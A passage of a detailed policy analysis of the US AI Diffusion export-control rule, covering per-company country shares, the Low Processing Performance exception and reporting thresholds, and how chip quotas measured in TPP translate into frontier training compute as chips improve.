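The shares would also have done little for a country building as much as Malaysia. Goujon and colleagues point out that a country could get around its own limit by working with vetted cloud companies. That would have been enough for most countries, but the roughly 3 gigawatts that Patel and colleagues counted under construction in Malaysia would hold about two million H100s. To fill that capacity at 7 percent each, UVEUs would need some 30 million H100-equivalents worldwide, or thirty companies the size of the one in the example. Seven NVEUs at the 2027 limit could fill it on their own. Malaysia's developers therefore depended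 heavily on how many NVEUs BIS would approve, which BIS did not specify.

Glueck and Brookings both argued that the shares would leave most countries with nothing. A company that put the maximum 7 percent in each country would reach the 25 percent limit after 3.57 countries, so Glueck wrote that the limits shrink 143 countries to "three and a half". In the commentary *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), Brookings expected each UVEU to pick three big markets, such as India and Brazil, and use 21 of its 25 percent there.

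The figure of 3.57 is the number of countries a company could fill to the maximum. The same company could instead place 1 percent of its total in each of 25 countries, which is 10,000 H100-equivalents per country in the million-chip example, and another UVEU could choose 25 different countries. Whether companies would have spread out depends on how much they save by building large sites, so the prediction that they would concentrate in a few countries is more about business strategy than a consequence of the rule. Very small markets might well have lost out, but many of them would have had few large AI data centers anyway.

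Glueck's complaint about the listed allies is sounder. An American company that used its full 25 percent in the other countries could place only 25 percent in all 18 allies together. BIS had presented those allies as nearly unrestricted, but they would have competed with India and Brazil for the half of their computing power that the American companies most likely to build there could place abroad. Companies with most of their chips in the United States, as Patel and colleagues describe the biggest ones, could still have placed more abroad.

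The shares covered chips that a UVEU itself owned, and it could use them only at its own facilities. It would have rented out computing time, and Nvidia could still have sold chips to an Indian company under the country allocation or to an NVEU. Brookings was therefore wrong to describe UVEUs as a "cartel" that would hand out scarce chips to foreign buyers. It was more convincing when it warned that new companies would struggle to win a place beside the established UVEUs, which would use their close ties with regulators to protect their position. The shares would have added to that problem, since a company could place few chips abroad until it already owned a great many.

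Even if the rule favored Microsoft, the company objected to it. In a February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to drop the numerical limits. He wrote that customers in countries like Poland, Switzerland and India had begun to doubt that Microsoft could supply the computing power they would need later. According to Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025), he also said that Beijing was using the limits to present itself as the more reliable supplier.

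Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and it expected a solid majority of its computing power to stay there. This is consistent with what Patel and colleagues say about the 50 percent minimum, although one year's spending is only a rough guide to the TPP a company owns. Microsoft's plans don't show how close it was to the other two limits.

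The post is good evidence that Microsoft did not want the shares, but weaker evidence against the claim that the rule favored large companies, because a limit can hurt a large company and still hurt its competitors more. Smith also wanted to keep the security standards and the vetting. Meeting those requirements takes a small operator about as much effort as a large one, and Glueck complained that no data center outside US jurisdiction could meet FedRAMP High as written, because one of its controls requires a location under US jurisdiction. If the administration had followed Microsoft's advice, Microsoft could have built as much as it liked in Malaysia while smaller competitors were still trying to qualify.

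## The exception for small orders and the reporting thresholds

A buyer that wanted fewer than about 1,700 H100s in a year needed neither vetting nor an ordinary license. License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) let sellers ship up to 26.9 million TPP of controlled chips per calendar year to each final owner, and these chips did not count toward the country allocation. The White House said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. BIS considered this limit well below the amount needed to train the most advanced AI models.

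### The annual limit

At 15,825 TPP each, 1,700 H100s come to 26,902,500 TPP, which is 2,500 over the limit of 26,900,000. A buyer could therefore have at most 1,699 H100s, or 212 eight-chip servers with a total of 1,696 chips. The same limit allows 5,388 of the older A100s.

The limit covered everything that one owner received under LPP, from all sellers and in all countries. Chips bought under an ordinary license did not count toward it, so a buyer could use both routes. In the earlier example, the Arvenian start-up's order exceeded Arvenia's allocation by 1,080 H100s. The start-up could have bought those chips, which total 17.1 million TPP, under LPP and still had 9.8 million TPP of its limit left. Other Arvenian companies could no longer get ordinary licenses, but each could still have bought up to 1,699 H100s a year under LPP.

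LPP applied everywhere except in the arms-embargoed destinations and Macau, and it excluded companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those places. It was useful even in the listed allied countries. For example, the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exception for allied buyers, but it could use LPP.

Under LPP, sellers had to ship directly to the owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security said this ruled out sales through distributors. LPP did not cover transfers within a country either, so a dealer in Arvenia could not import servers under it and resell them to a local university. Freight forwarders could still handle the goods in transit. The condition made it easier to know who would end up with the chips, but it would have inconvenienced small buyers, who often get their computers from a local dealer.

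### Who counts as the owner

The regulation defines the owner as the "ultimate parent entity", so a group with a dozen subsidiaries in five countries has a single limit of 26.9 million TPP. In the preamble, BIS referred only to the entity that owns the chips, which could be read as giving each subsidiary its own limit, but the regulation is the binding text.

BIS did not say whether a state counts as the ultimate parent of its public universities and hospitals, although universities were among the main buyers it had in mind for the exception. If the state is the parent, all of these institutions together can buy about 1,700 H100s a year. If each university is its own parent, each can buy that many.

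If a different organization was going to operate the chips, an owner based in the United States or a listed ally could count them against that organization's limit instead of its own. For example, a Canadian company that owned servers run by an Arvenian hospital could count them against the hospital's limit and keep its own for other purchases. This option seems designed for leasing, but a Canadian company with twenty such customers could have acquired about 34,000 H100s under LPP in one year.

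### Certificates and notices

*§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the text of the exception on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, divides the paperwork between buyer and seller.

| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Signs a certificate for the seller | Before the seller uses LPP |
| Seller | Notifies BIS of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP | Before shipping |
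| Seller | Sends BIS a copy of the certificate | Within 30 days of shipping |
| Buyer | Notifies BIS that it has received 26.9 million TPP | As soon as the last shipment arrives |

In the certificate, the buyer agreed not to pass the chips to prohibited users and stated that it had not already received 26.9 million TPP under LPP that year. According to the preamble, the buyer also had to certify that the new order would not take it over the limit, but BIS left this out of the regulation's text. A buyer that had already received 26 million TPP that year could therefore have truthfully signed the certificate for an order of another 26 million. The sale would have broken the annual limit, but the seller could not have known this from the certificate.

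An order of 25 eight-chip H100 servers falls just below the 3.2 million TPP threshold, and 26 servers exceed it. The regulation requires notice of a shipment "of 3,200,000", the preamble uses "more than", and a law firm's summary on JD Supra describes the requirement as covering that amount or more. The difference in wording hardly matters, because few shipments would total exactly 3.2 million TPP.

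The seller only had to email the notice to BIS and did not have to wait for an answer. BIS was stricter with another exception, which covers certain chips for China and other arms-embargoed destinations and requires notice 25 days before export. The LPP threshold also applied to each shipment separately, so a seller could have sent all 212 servers in nine smaller shipments without notifying BIS in advance.

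BIS would still have received the certificates afterwards, but their prescribed wording gives only a general description of the goods and their export classification, not the quantity. For goods leaving the United States, BIS could have checked the quantities in the exporters' electronic declarations. Its notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75* (2025), created a code for marking LPP shipments in those declarations. Servers going straight from Taiwan to Arvenia would not normally appear in them, so BIS would have depended on the emails and on the buyer's honesty.

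### A university with two suppliers

Suppose a private university in Arvenia orders 100 eight-chip H100 servers from one manufacturer in February 2026 and wants 120 more from another manufacturer in September.

The first order is 800 chips, or 12.66 million TPP. The university signs the certificate. The manufacturer notifies BIS before shipping because the order exceeds 3.2 million TPP, then sends BIS the certificate within 30 days. The university has 14.24 million TPP left for the year.

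The second order has 960 chips, or 15.19 million TPP, which puts the university 952,000 TPP over its limit. The second manufacturer may not know about the February order, so the university has to add up the two orders itself. It can buy 112 servers now, which brings its total across both orders to 26,839,200 TPP. It can buy the other eight in January, when its limit resets, or the manufacturer can apply for a license to export them, and those eight would then count toward Arvenia's allocation. If the university owns a company that also wants H100s, that company has to wait until January too.

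The university must tell BIS when it has received the maximum of 26.9 million TPP. Read literally, this requirement never applies, because the university is 60,800 TPP short and another server would put it over the limit. Almost no combination of real chips adds up to exactly 26.9 million. Although BIS didn't write the rule this way, it presumably wanted to hear from buyers that had effectively used up their limit.

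### The threshold for buyers in allied countries

Companies based in the listed allies could buy any number of chips without a license. To keep track of the largest buyers, BIS set a reporting threshold of a cumulative 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents.

Every allied buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the United States and the listed allies, and not to rent those companies computing power for training the AI models that the rule controlled. The seller always had to obtain the certificate, but had to send it to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP in total.

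This threshold was harder to apply than the LPP limit. BIS did not say what period the total covered or whether a seller had to include chips bought from its competitors. If a Danish company bought 10,000 H100s from each of two sellers, it would have 316.5 million TPP, but each seller would know of only 158 million. The certificate did not ask for a running total. The seller also had to report before the first shipment, when even the buyer might not know how much it would eventually need.

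These gaps were not very serious. The buyer had made the same promises whether or not BIS held a copy, and a missed report would not have let the buyer get more chips than the rule allowed.

### Many small buyers

Gaps in LPP mattered more, because buyers could use it to get around the country allocation. BIS limited how much each owner could buy in a calendar year, but not the number of owners. Thirty owners buying the maximum in one year would receive 807 million TPP, more than a country's whole allocation for 2025 to 2027. Ten owners could reach the same total by buying the maximum in each of the three years. A single owner could buy three years' maximum, about 5,100 H100s, in little more than a year by buying in December 2025, during 2026 and in January 2027.

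The danger was that one person might secretly control thirty companies, or that thirty real companies might rent their chips to the same customer. Thirty hospitals with their own servers would not have been a concern. Unlike the certificate for allied buyers, the LPP certificate did not mention renting out computing power. LPP also did not stop several owners from putting their chips in the same building. In November 2026, BIS instead set its 12 million TPP threshold for a data center or a linked group of data centers.

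The most detailed public criticism came from Anthropic, an American AI developer that supported the rule. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company asked BIS to lower the LPP limit because of the risk of smuggling. It estimated that 1,700 H100s cost about $40 million and objected that orders of that size would go ahead without review. It also wrote that Chinese companies were quickly setting up shell companies in other countries, and cited a case in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to supply the Chinese developer DeepSeek with servers containing Nvidia chips.

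At the price Anthropic used, ten shell companies could buy $390 million of H100s if each used one year's LPP limit. This is only a rough comparison, since nobody alleged that the Singapore scheme used LPP, and no one seems to have published an estimate of how many chips buyers could or would have obtained by combining LPP orders. Anthropic has an interest in tight controls because it competes with Chinese developers, but it accepted that the exception served legitimate buyers. It didn't propose a new limit and suggested that the government committee that reviews buyers set one.

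BIS had partly addressed this concern. Buyers had to certify that they were within the limit, subsidiaries shared their parent's limit, and BIS received notices that could have revealed a suspicious pattern, such as ten new companies at one address each ordering 1,690 H100s. The exclusion of companies with Chinese parents also addressed a real problem. According to The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, the former State Department official Chris McGuire said that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through a loophole that opened when BIS stopped enforcing the rule.

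These safeguards would have worked well against a company that exceeded its limit by mistake or whose ownership was public, but they were much weaker against a smuggler. A shell company with a hired local owner could sign the certificate, and LPP did not require proof of who controlled the company. By the time BIS noticed a pattern, the chips could have left the country. False certificates would have made prosecution easier, but only if BIS had enough staff to find them. Anthropic also wanted more funding for enforcement.

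The Trump administration considered reducing the limit to 500 H100s, according to one unnamed source in InnovationAus' *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*. The law firm Steptoe's commentary *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* attributes a similar suggestion to former officials, who wanted to bring more shipments under oversight. A $390 million purchase would then have taken 34 shell companies instead of ten. Needing more companies would have made a scheme harder to hide, but setting one up costs little compared with $12 million worth of chips. Every honest buyer that wanted between 500 and 1,700 H100s would also have needed a license. Checking who owned new buyers would probably have prevented more smuggling than lowering the limit.

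A later draft rule set its limit for small orders at 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. That is fewer chips than the LPP exception's limit in H100s, but it would have allowed more TPP because a GB300 is much more powerful than an H100.

### Four months on paper

There appears to be no public record of anyone using LPP. Sellers had little reason to use it, because in the four months before BIS dropped enforcement they could still ship to most countries without a license or an exception.

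The LPP exception could have helped only where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required licenses, such as in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. But § 740.2 of the regulations lists the only exceptions that sellers may use for controlled chips going to those countries, and BIS mistakenly left LPP off the list. BIS clearly meant LPP to cover those countries, because its notice on the new code allowed LPP shipments to every country except Macau and the arms-embargoed destinations. A cautious seller would probably still have applied for a license.

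The rule was still in the regulations in mid-2026 but was not being enforced, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed "a number of license exceptions" and kept the one for chip manufacturing. LPP was presumably among those removed, since the country allocations it was meant to ease were gone.

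## What the quotas meant in training compute

BIS wanted the quotas to limit who could train frontier models, but TPP measures speed, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A small cluster can reach the same total as a large one by running for longer. Working out how much training a quota allowed therefore requires converting speed into operations. BIS published no conversion, although its definitions contain most of what is needed.

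### What BIS aimed for

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limits for National Validated End Users (NVEUs) "approximately 12 months, or one generation" behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. This was the closest it came to explaining its numbers, and it did not publish the underlying analysis.

BIS was vaguer about the other quotas. It wrote that the LPP exception covered quantities "well below" what the most advanced models need, and that the country allocation would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The only training threshold it gave as a number of operations is in a separate control on model weights.

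### The 10^26 threshold for model weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The rule required a license to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) if its training took 10^26 operations or more. BIS would generally have refused licenses for destinations outside the listed allies.

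BIS reasoned that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

The threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the training compute of the largest models of the time. According to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the first model to pass it was Grok-3, which the American developer xAI released in February 2025, a month after the rule. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed the threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. BIS had partly prepared for this growth by excluding closed models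 trained with fewer operations than needed to match the best open model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

BIS also explained how to count operations, using a simple network with N weights. Running one piece of training data through the network takes one multiply-accumulate per weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6ND operations. A model with a trillion weights, all of them used for every piece of text, would reach 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion pieces.

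A model's count of training operations included fine-tuning and any other later training, and sometimes another model's training as well. If more than a tenth of the operations involved unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the weights of the model that generated the data were also unpublished, the developer had to add that model's training too. Suppose an Arvenian university with a few hundred H100s spent perhaps a few weeks training a small model, mostly on the unpublished output of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations. The small model would then count as a 10^26 model as well. A model's count can therefore be a very poor guide to how many chips its developer owns.

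### From TPP to operations

For a cluster that does nothing but train, the conversion is:

operations = aggregate TPP ÷ bit length × 10^12 × utilization × seconds

Dividing TPP by the bit length removes its weighting and leaves the peak speed in trillions of operations per second. The factor of 10^12 converts this to operations per second. Utilization is the share of peak speed used for operations that the 6ND formula counts. It is always well below 100 percent, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and large clusters lose time to breakdowns. SemiAnalysis found a gap between the H100's advertised and sustained speeds that would keep a cluster's utilization under 75 percent even if its chips never waited for data.

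BIS gave no figure for utilization. At an assumed 40 percent, with 16-bit arithmetic, the country allocation works out as follows:

- 790,000,000 ÷ 16 = 49,375,000 trillion operations per second, or about 4.94 × 10^19
- 40 percent of that is about 1.98 × 10^19 operations per second
- 10^26 ÷ (1.98 × 10^19) is about 5.06 million seconds, or 59 days

| Quota | TPP | Time to 10^26, 16-bit | Time to 10^26, 8-bit | Operations in 100 days, 16-bit |
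|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPP, one year's limit | 26.9 million | 4.7 years | 2.4 years | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Reporting threshold for allied buyers | 253 million | 183 days | 91 days | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| NVEU, early 2025 | 633 million | 73 days | 37 days | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Country allocation | 790 million | 59 days | 29 days | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Country allocation, doubled | 1,580 million | 29 days | 15 days | 3.4 × 10^26 |
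| NVEU, 2027 | 5,064 million | 9 days | 4.6 days | 1.1 × 10^27 |

Only the LPP limit would have kept a buyer below 10^26 operations. Even a buyer at the smallest NVEU limit could have reached that total in two and a half months. BIS evidently wanted to keep buyers behind a moving frontier and did not tie the quotas to its own 10^26 threshold for model weights. A cluster at the reporting threshold for allied buyers, about 16,000 H100s, would have reached 10^26 in almost exactly half a year. That may be a coincidence, since 16,000 is also a round number.

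The 8-bit column shows why there is no fixed conversion between TPP and the 10^26-operation threshold. TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, but the control on model weights counts each as one operation. A developer who switches a cluster of H100s from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore reaches 10^26 operations in half the time with the same chips.

Halving is the best case, because memory and the links between chips don't become twice as fast, so utilization tends to fall. Developers also usually keep the most error-prone steps in a longer format.

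### One cluster, one owner, nothing but training

The conversion treats all the chips in a quota as a single machine. This is reasonable for an NVEU, since one company could put its whole allowance for a country in one place, but a country allocation would normally have gone to several buyers. In the Arvenian example, the research institute has 25,000 H100s and would need 117 days to reach 10^26. The telecom company would need 183 days, and the start-up, with the remaining 8,920 chips, almost 11 months. They could match the 59 days in the table only by pooling their chips in one cluster.

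They would have had difficulty renting more computing power abroad, because allied buyers had to promise not to rent it to outsiders to train such models. BIS also told cloud providers to treat training such a model for a company from outside the listed allies as a warning sign, and to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights.

Most chips are not used for frontier training. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top developers. A bank or hospital that buys H100s uses up a country's TPP quota as fast as an AI developer does, but it doesn't train models with anything close to 10^26 operations.

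The choice of utilization matters less than these assumptions. The 59 days for a country allocation become 78 at 30 percent utilization and 47 at 50 percent.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. A buyer with one year's LPP limit would need 4.7 years to train a 10^26 model, and so would not train one at all. In one year it could perform about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. That was far from the frontier by 2025, so "well below" was a fair description. A buyer that used its full LPP limit three years running would have had enough chips to repeat GPT-4's training in about four months.

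### The quotas against actual models

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from the hardware and training time, from the size of the model and its data, or, less reliably, from test scores. The table shows how long the chips allowed under each quota would have taken to perform the same number of operations, again assuming 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization.

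| Model | Estimated operations | Country allocation | NVEU, late 2025 (100,000 H100s) | NVEU, 2027 (320,000 H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 12 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 88 days | 44 days | 14 days |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 270 days | 135 days | 42 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 293 days | 146 days | 46 days |

Epoch labels the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 speculative. Grok-3's release date allows a rough check on the conversion. The model came out five and a half months after xAI's Colossus 1 data center reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024. The 135 days in the table fit within that period and leave some time for testing and later training.

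BIS had less support for its claim that the country allocation would keep buyers from training frontier models. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and a country that gave its whole allocation of 790 million TPP to one project could have matched it in under ten months. Few governments would have done this, and most of the chips would have had other owners. The quota would therefore probably have worked as BIS intended, but more because the chips were divided among buyers than because the allocation was too small.

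The largest training runs have almost certainly grown since Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. Extrapolated from Grok-3, that trend would have brought the largest runs to about 2.3 × 10^27 operations by February 2026. An NVEU with 120,000 H100-equivalents, its limit at that time, would have needed a year and a half for such a run. At the 2027 limit, it would have needed seven months.

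Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) A buyer with good training methods could have come closer to the frontier than its TPP suggests.

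### Would the 12-month lag have held?

BIS set the NVEU limits by cluster size, so the most direct test of its forecasts is to compare the limits with the largest clusters. Epoch AI tracks the world's largest AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements, and expresses their capacity in H100-equivalents. If BIS forecast well, each NVEU limit should be close to the size of the largest cluster one year earlier.

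| Date | NVEU limit (H100-equivalents) | Largest data center one year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2025 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| October 1, 2025 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| January 1, 2026 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| April 1, 2026 | 170,000 | 200,000 |
| July 1, 2026 | 220,000 | 300,000 |
| October 1, 2026 | 270,000 | 300,000 |
| January 1, 2027 | 320,000 | 470,000 |

BIS's figures match the record surprisingly well. The rows up to January 2026 prove little, because the data centers already existed when BIS wrote the rule. From April 2026 on, BIS was forecasting, and its figures stayed within about 30 percent of the record until the end of the year. Epoch considers its figures for these sites accurate to within a factor of 1.3 about 80 percent of the time, so most of the gaps are too small to mean much.

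The lag would have grown to 26 months by December 2027, because the record had passed 320,000 in October 2025 and BIS kept the limit at that level for all of 2027. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the largest data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had reached 1.5 million, so at the end of 2027 an NVEU would have been limited to about a fifth of the previous year's record. BIS could have raised the limit in a new rule, but the 2025 text would not have raised it automatically.

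These figures use Epoch's comparison of chips by 8-bit speed, while TPP uses whichever format gives the highest rating. Some newer chips therefore use up more of a TPP limit than Epoch's count would suggest.

A more serious problem is that BIS promised a lag behind the clusters "needed to train" the best models, and the largest data center may not be one of those. Epoch points out that a developer might not use a whole site as one training cluster. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that the leading models of late 2025, probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, were the right size for the 100,000-H100 clusters of 2024. This is one commentator's estimate, which the developers have not confirmed. If it is right, an NVEU at its limit in late 2025 would have had enough chips to repeat the pretraining of the best models just as they came out. The run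 would still have taken several months, and by then its competitors would have been working on the next generation.

Cluster size also grows more slowly than training compute. On Epoch's trend, the largest data center grows 3.3-fold a year. Training runs also get 1.4 times longer each year, and together these give 4.6-fold growth, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. A limit on chips restricts only cluster size. A company with a third of a rival's chips can do the same amount of training in three times as long, provided the run stays within a year or so. An NVEU that was 12 months behind in hardware could therefore have been less than 12 months behind in training compute if it ran its training for longer.

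### Experiments and inference

A final training run uses only part of a developer's computing power. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that the big companies use a lot of it on experiments to find the best way to train. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. In 2024, most of the research share had gone to experiments rather than final runs.

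If an Arvenian developer held the entire country allocation but could use only a quarter of it for its final training run, 10^26 operations would take 234 days instead of 59. The developer would also have less compute for the experiments that make a long run worthwhile.

Measured by total computing power, NVEUs would have been much more than 12 months behind. OpenAI used roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The NVEU limit for late 2025 was 100,000, about what OpenAI had two years earlier. Even the 2027 limit was below OpenAI's total at the end of 2024. An NVEU could have narrowed the gap by getting approval in several countries.

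BIS could defend counting every chip the same way, whatever its use. An owner can switch chips from inference to training if the network between them is good enough, and a regulator that exempted inference would have to keep checking what the chips were doing. But counting every chip meant that the quotas also limited uses BIS did not want to restrict.

### Reinforcement learning

Training has also become harder to distinguish from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it often takes most of the computing power. Copies of the model can do this in separate places and send back only the text and the scores, whereas pretraining needs a large, tightly connected cluster because thousands of chips have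 to exchange their results at every step.

BIS built the quotas around the danger of large clusters, so the shift toward reinforcement learning weakens its argument. According to the forum post on scaling laws, the leading models of late 2025 went through reinforcement learning on the same scale as their pretraining. If so, a developer could do perhaps half of the training on scattered chips that BIS would have considered harmless.

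The threshold for model weights copes with this better than the quotas do. BIS told developers to count the operations in all steps of pretraining and later training, which presumably includes the attempts, although its worked example doesn't cover them. It also limited how much training a company could add to a published model before the result came under control. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of what it would take to match the best published model if that was more. A company that took a leading open model and added reinforcement learning on the scale of its pretraining would have gone well past that. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, another of the rule's small inconsistencies.)

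### Training across several sites

The NVEU limits rested on the assumption that a cluster stays in one country. According to Epoch AI, Google and OpenAI trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 on several clusters each. Epoch AI also says that training across separate campuses is uncommon and that developers have shown it to work only below the frontier scale. Both statements can be true if some of those clusters were close together, but how far apart they were is unclear.

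If training over long distances became routine, the per-country limits would constrain training much less. Suppose an NVEU had approval in Malaysia, Indonesia and India in October 2025. It could own 100,000 H100-equivalents in each, or 300,000 in total. The largest single data center had reached 300,000 only in June, so the lag would have shrunk from about 12 months to three. Slow links between the sites would have wasted some of that capacity, but not necessarily most of it.

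To stop such a run, BIS would have had to rely on the requirement that vetted companies get permission for the largest training runs. That requirement is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because an inspector can check a chip limit by counting servers but has to examine software or network traffic to see that three data centers are training one model.

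## What a fixed quota buys when chips improve

BIS set its quotas when the H100 was the standard AI chip, but they were to run until the end of 2027. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so each one uses more of a quota. That is fair if a chip with twice the TPP does twice the work, which is only partly true of the newest chips.

### Fewer chips in each generation

The ratings below use dense speeds. Nvidia's H200 specifications and H100 data sheet list the same sparse 8-bit speed, 3,958 trillion operations per second. Halving that gives the dense speed, and multiplying the dense speed by 8 bits gives both chips a rating of 15,832.

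It is easy to calculate TPP from the wrong speed. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, an article in the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, gives Nvidia's B200 roughly 10,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, while IFP's figures imply 4,500. The higher figure is close to the chip's sparse speed and would give it a TPP of 80,000 instead of 36,000.

| Chip | Dense speed that gives the highest rating (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chips in 790 million TPP |
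|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 158,300 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 49,900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 49,900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 21,900 |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 4,614 at 8 bits | 36,912 | 21,400 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 14,600 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 13,200 |
| AMD MI355X | 10,066 at 6 bits | 60,396 | 13,100 |
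| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | 5,600 |

The GB300 is the version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72 chips, and it runs a little faster than the B300s in ordinary eight-chip servers. Ironwood is a recent generation of the TPU, the AI chip that Google designs mainly for its own data centers.

Nvidia advertises 4-bit speeds of 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference on Rubin, its 2026 generation of chips. The inference speed applies when the chip compresses data as it calculates. The table uses the training speed. If BIS accepted the inference speed as a dense speed, each Rubin would have a total processing performance of 200,000, and a country could license only 3,950 of them.

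A full allocation of newer chips also costs less. IFP collected cloud rental prices for newer servers in late 2025 and assumed that purchase prices differ in the same proportion. On that assumption, filling the quota with B200s costs about 69 percent as much as filling it with H200s, and using B300s costs about 54 percent as much. CSIS's figure of $1.25 billion for H100s works out to $25,000 per chip. If an H200 cost the same, filling the quota with B300s would cost roughly $670 million.

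### How short formats raise the rating

Like the H100, the B200 runs twice as fast when the numbers it processes are half as long. It performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, so its total processing performance is 36,000 in both cases.

In the B300, Nvidia made 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. The chip rates 36,000 at 8 bits and 54,000 at 4 bits, and its TPP is the higher of the two. That is 50 percent above the B200's TPP, although the two chips are equally fast at 8 bits. AMD's MI355X gets the same 50 percent increase from an unusual 6-bit format, which runs as fast as its 4-bit format. It rates about 40,300 at 4 or 8 bits and 60,400 at 6 bits.

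The definition makes no exception for very short number formats. BIS wrote it in October 2023 to provide a clear formula, because companies had complained that the earlier measure, "bits x TOPS", could be calculated in several ways. If an operation multiplies two numbers of different lengths, the longer one sets the bit length, so multiplying a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number counts as an 8-bit operation.

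Developers often mix number formats. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS partly with 4-bit numbers, but according to IFP, the chips had to run at their 8-bit speed because the formats were mixed. Industry experts told IFP in late 2025 that no AI company was yet getting the extra 4-bit speed in training. Google and Anthropic relied on chips that don't support 4-bit training. Nvidia had trained a small model, with 12 billion weights, at 4 bits without much loss of quality. ChinaTalk states that newer models are being trained at 4 bits, but it doesn't name any.

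Earlier number formats took three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI data that IFP cites. If 4-bit training spreads at the same pace, most developers will adopt it around 2028, after the last year of the quotas. Until then, a buyer of B300s gives up quota for 4-bit speed it mostly can't use in training.

IFP stopped relying on TPP for this reason. In an earlier report, it had used TPP to estimate that the United States would gain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China. In its later report, it gave a range, from 21 times if 4-bit arithmetic turned out to be useless to 49 times if developers could use it fully.

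### What the sum leaves out

TPP doesn't measure memory, which matters most in the second of the two stages of inference. In the first stage, a chip processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, it generates the answer piece by piece, reading the model's weights from memory again for each piece.

The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes per second, according to Nvidia's data sheet. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and reads 4.8 terabytes per second. In Nvidia's tests, the H200 ran the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 1.9 times as fast as the H100, and a model the size of GPT-3 1.6 times as fast. Part of the gain came from the larger memory, which let the H200 handle 32 requests at once in the Llama test, compared with eight for the H100. Chipmakers choose tests that favor their new products, so 1.9 is probably near the top of the range.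 But a country that filled its quota with H200s could still serve more users than one that filled it with H100s, and BIS's dashboard would have shown the same total for both.

The next table uses IFP's figures for eight-chip servers to show what one country allocation contains if a single type of chip fills it.

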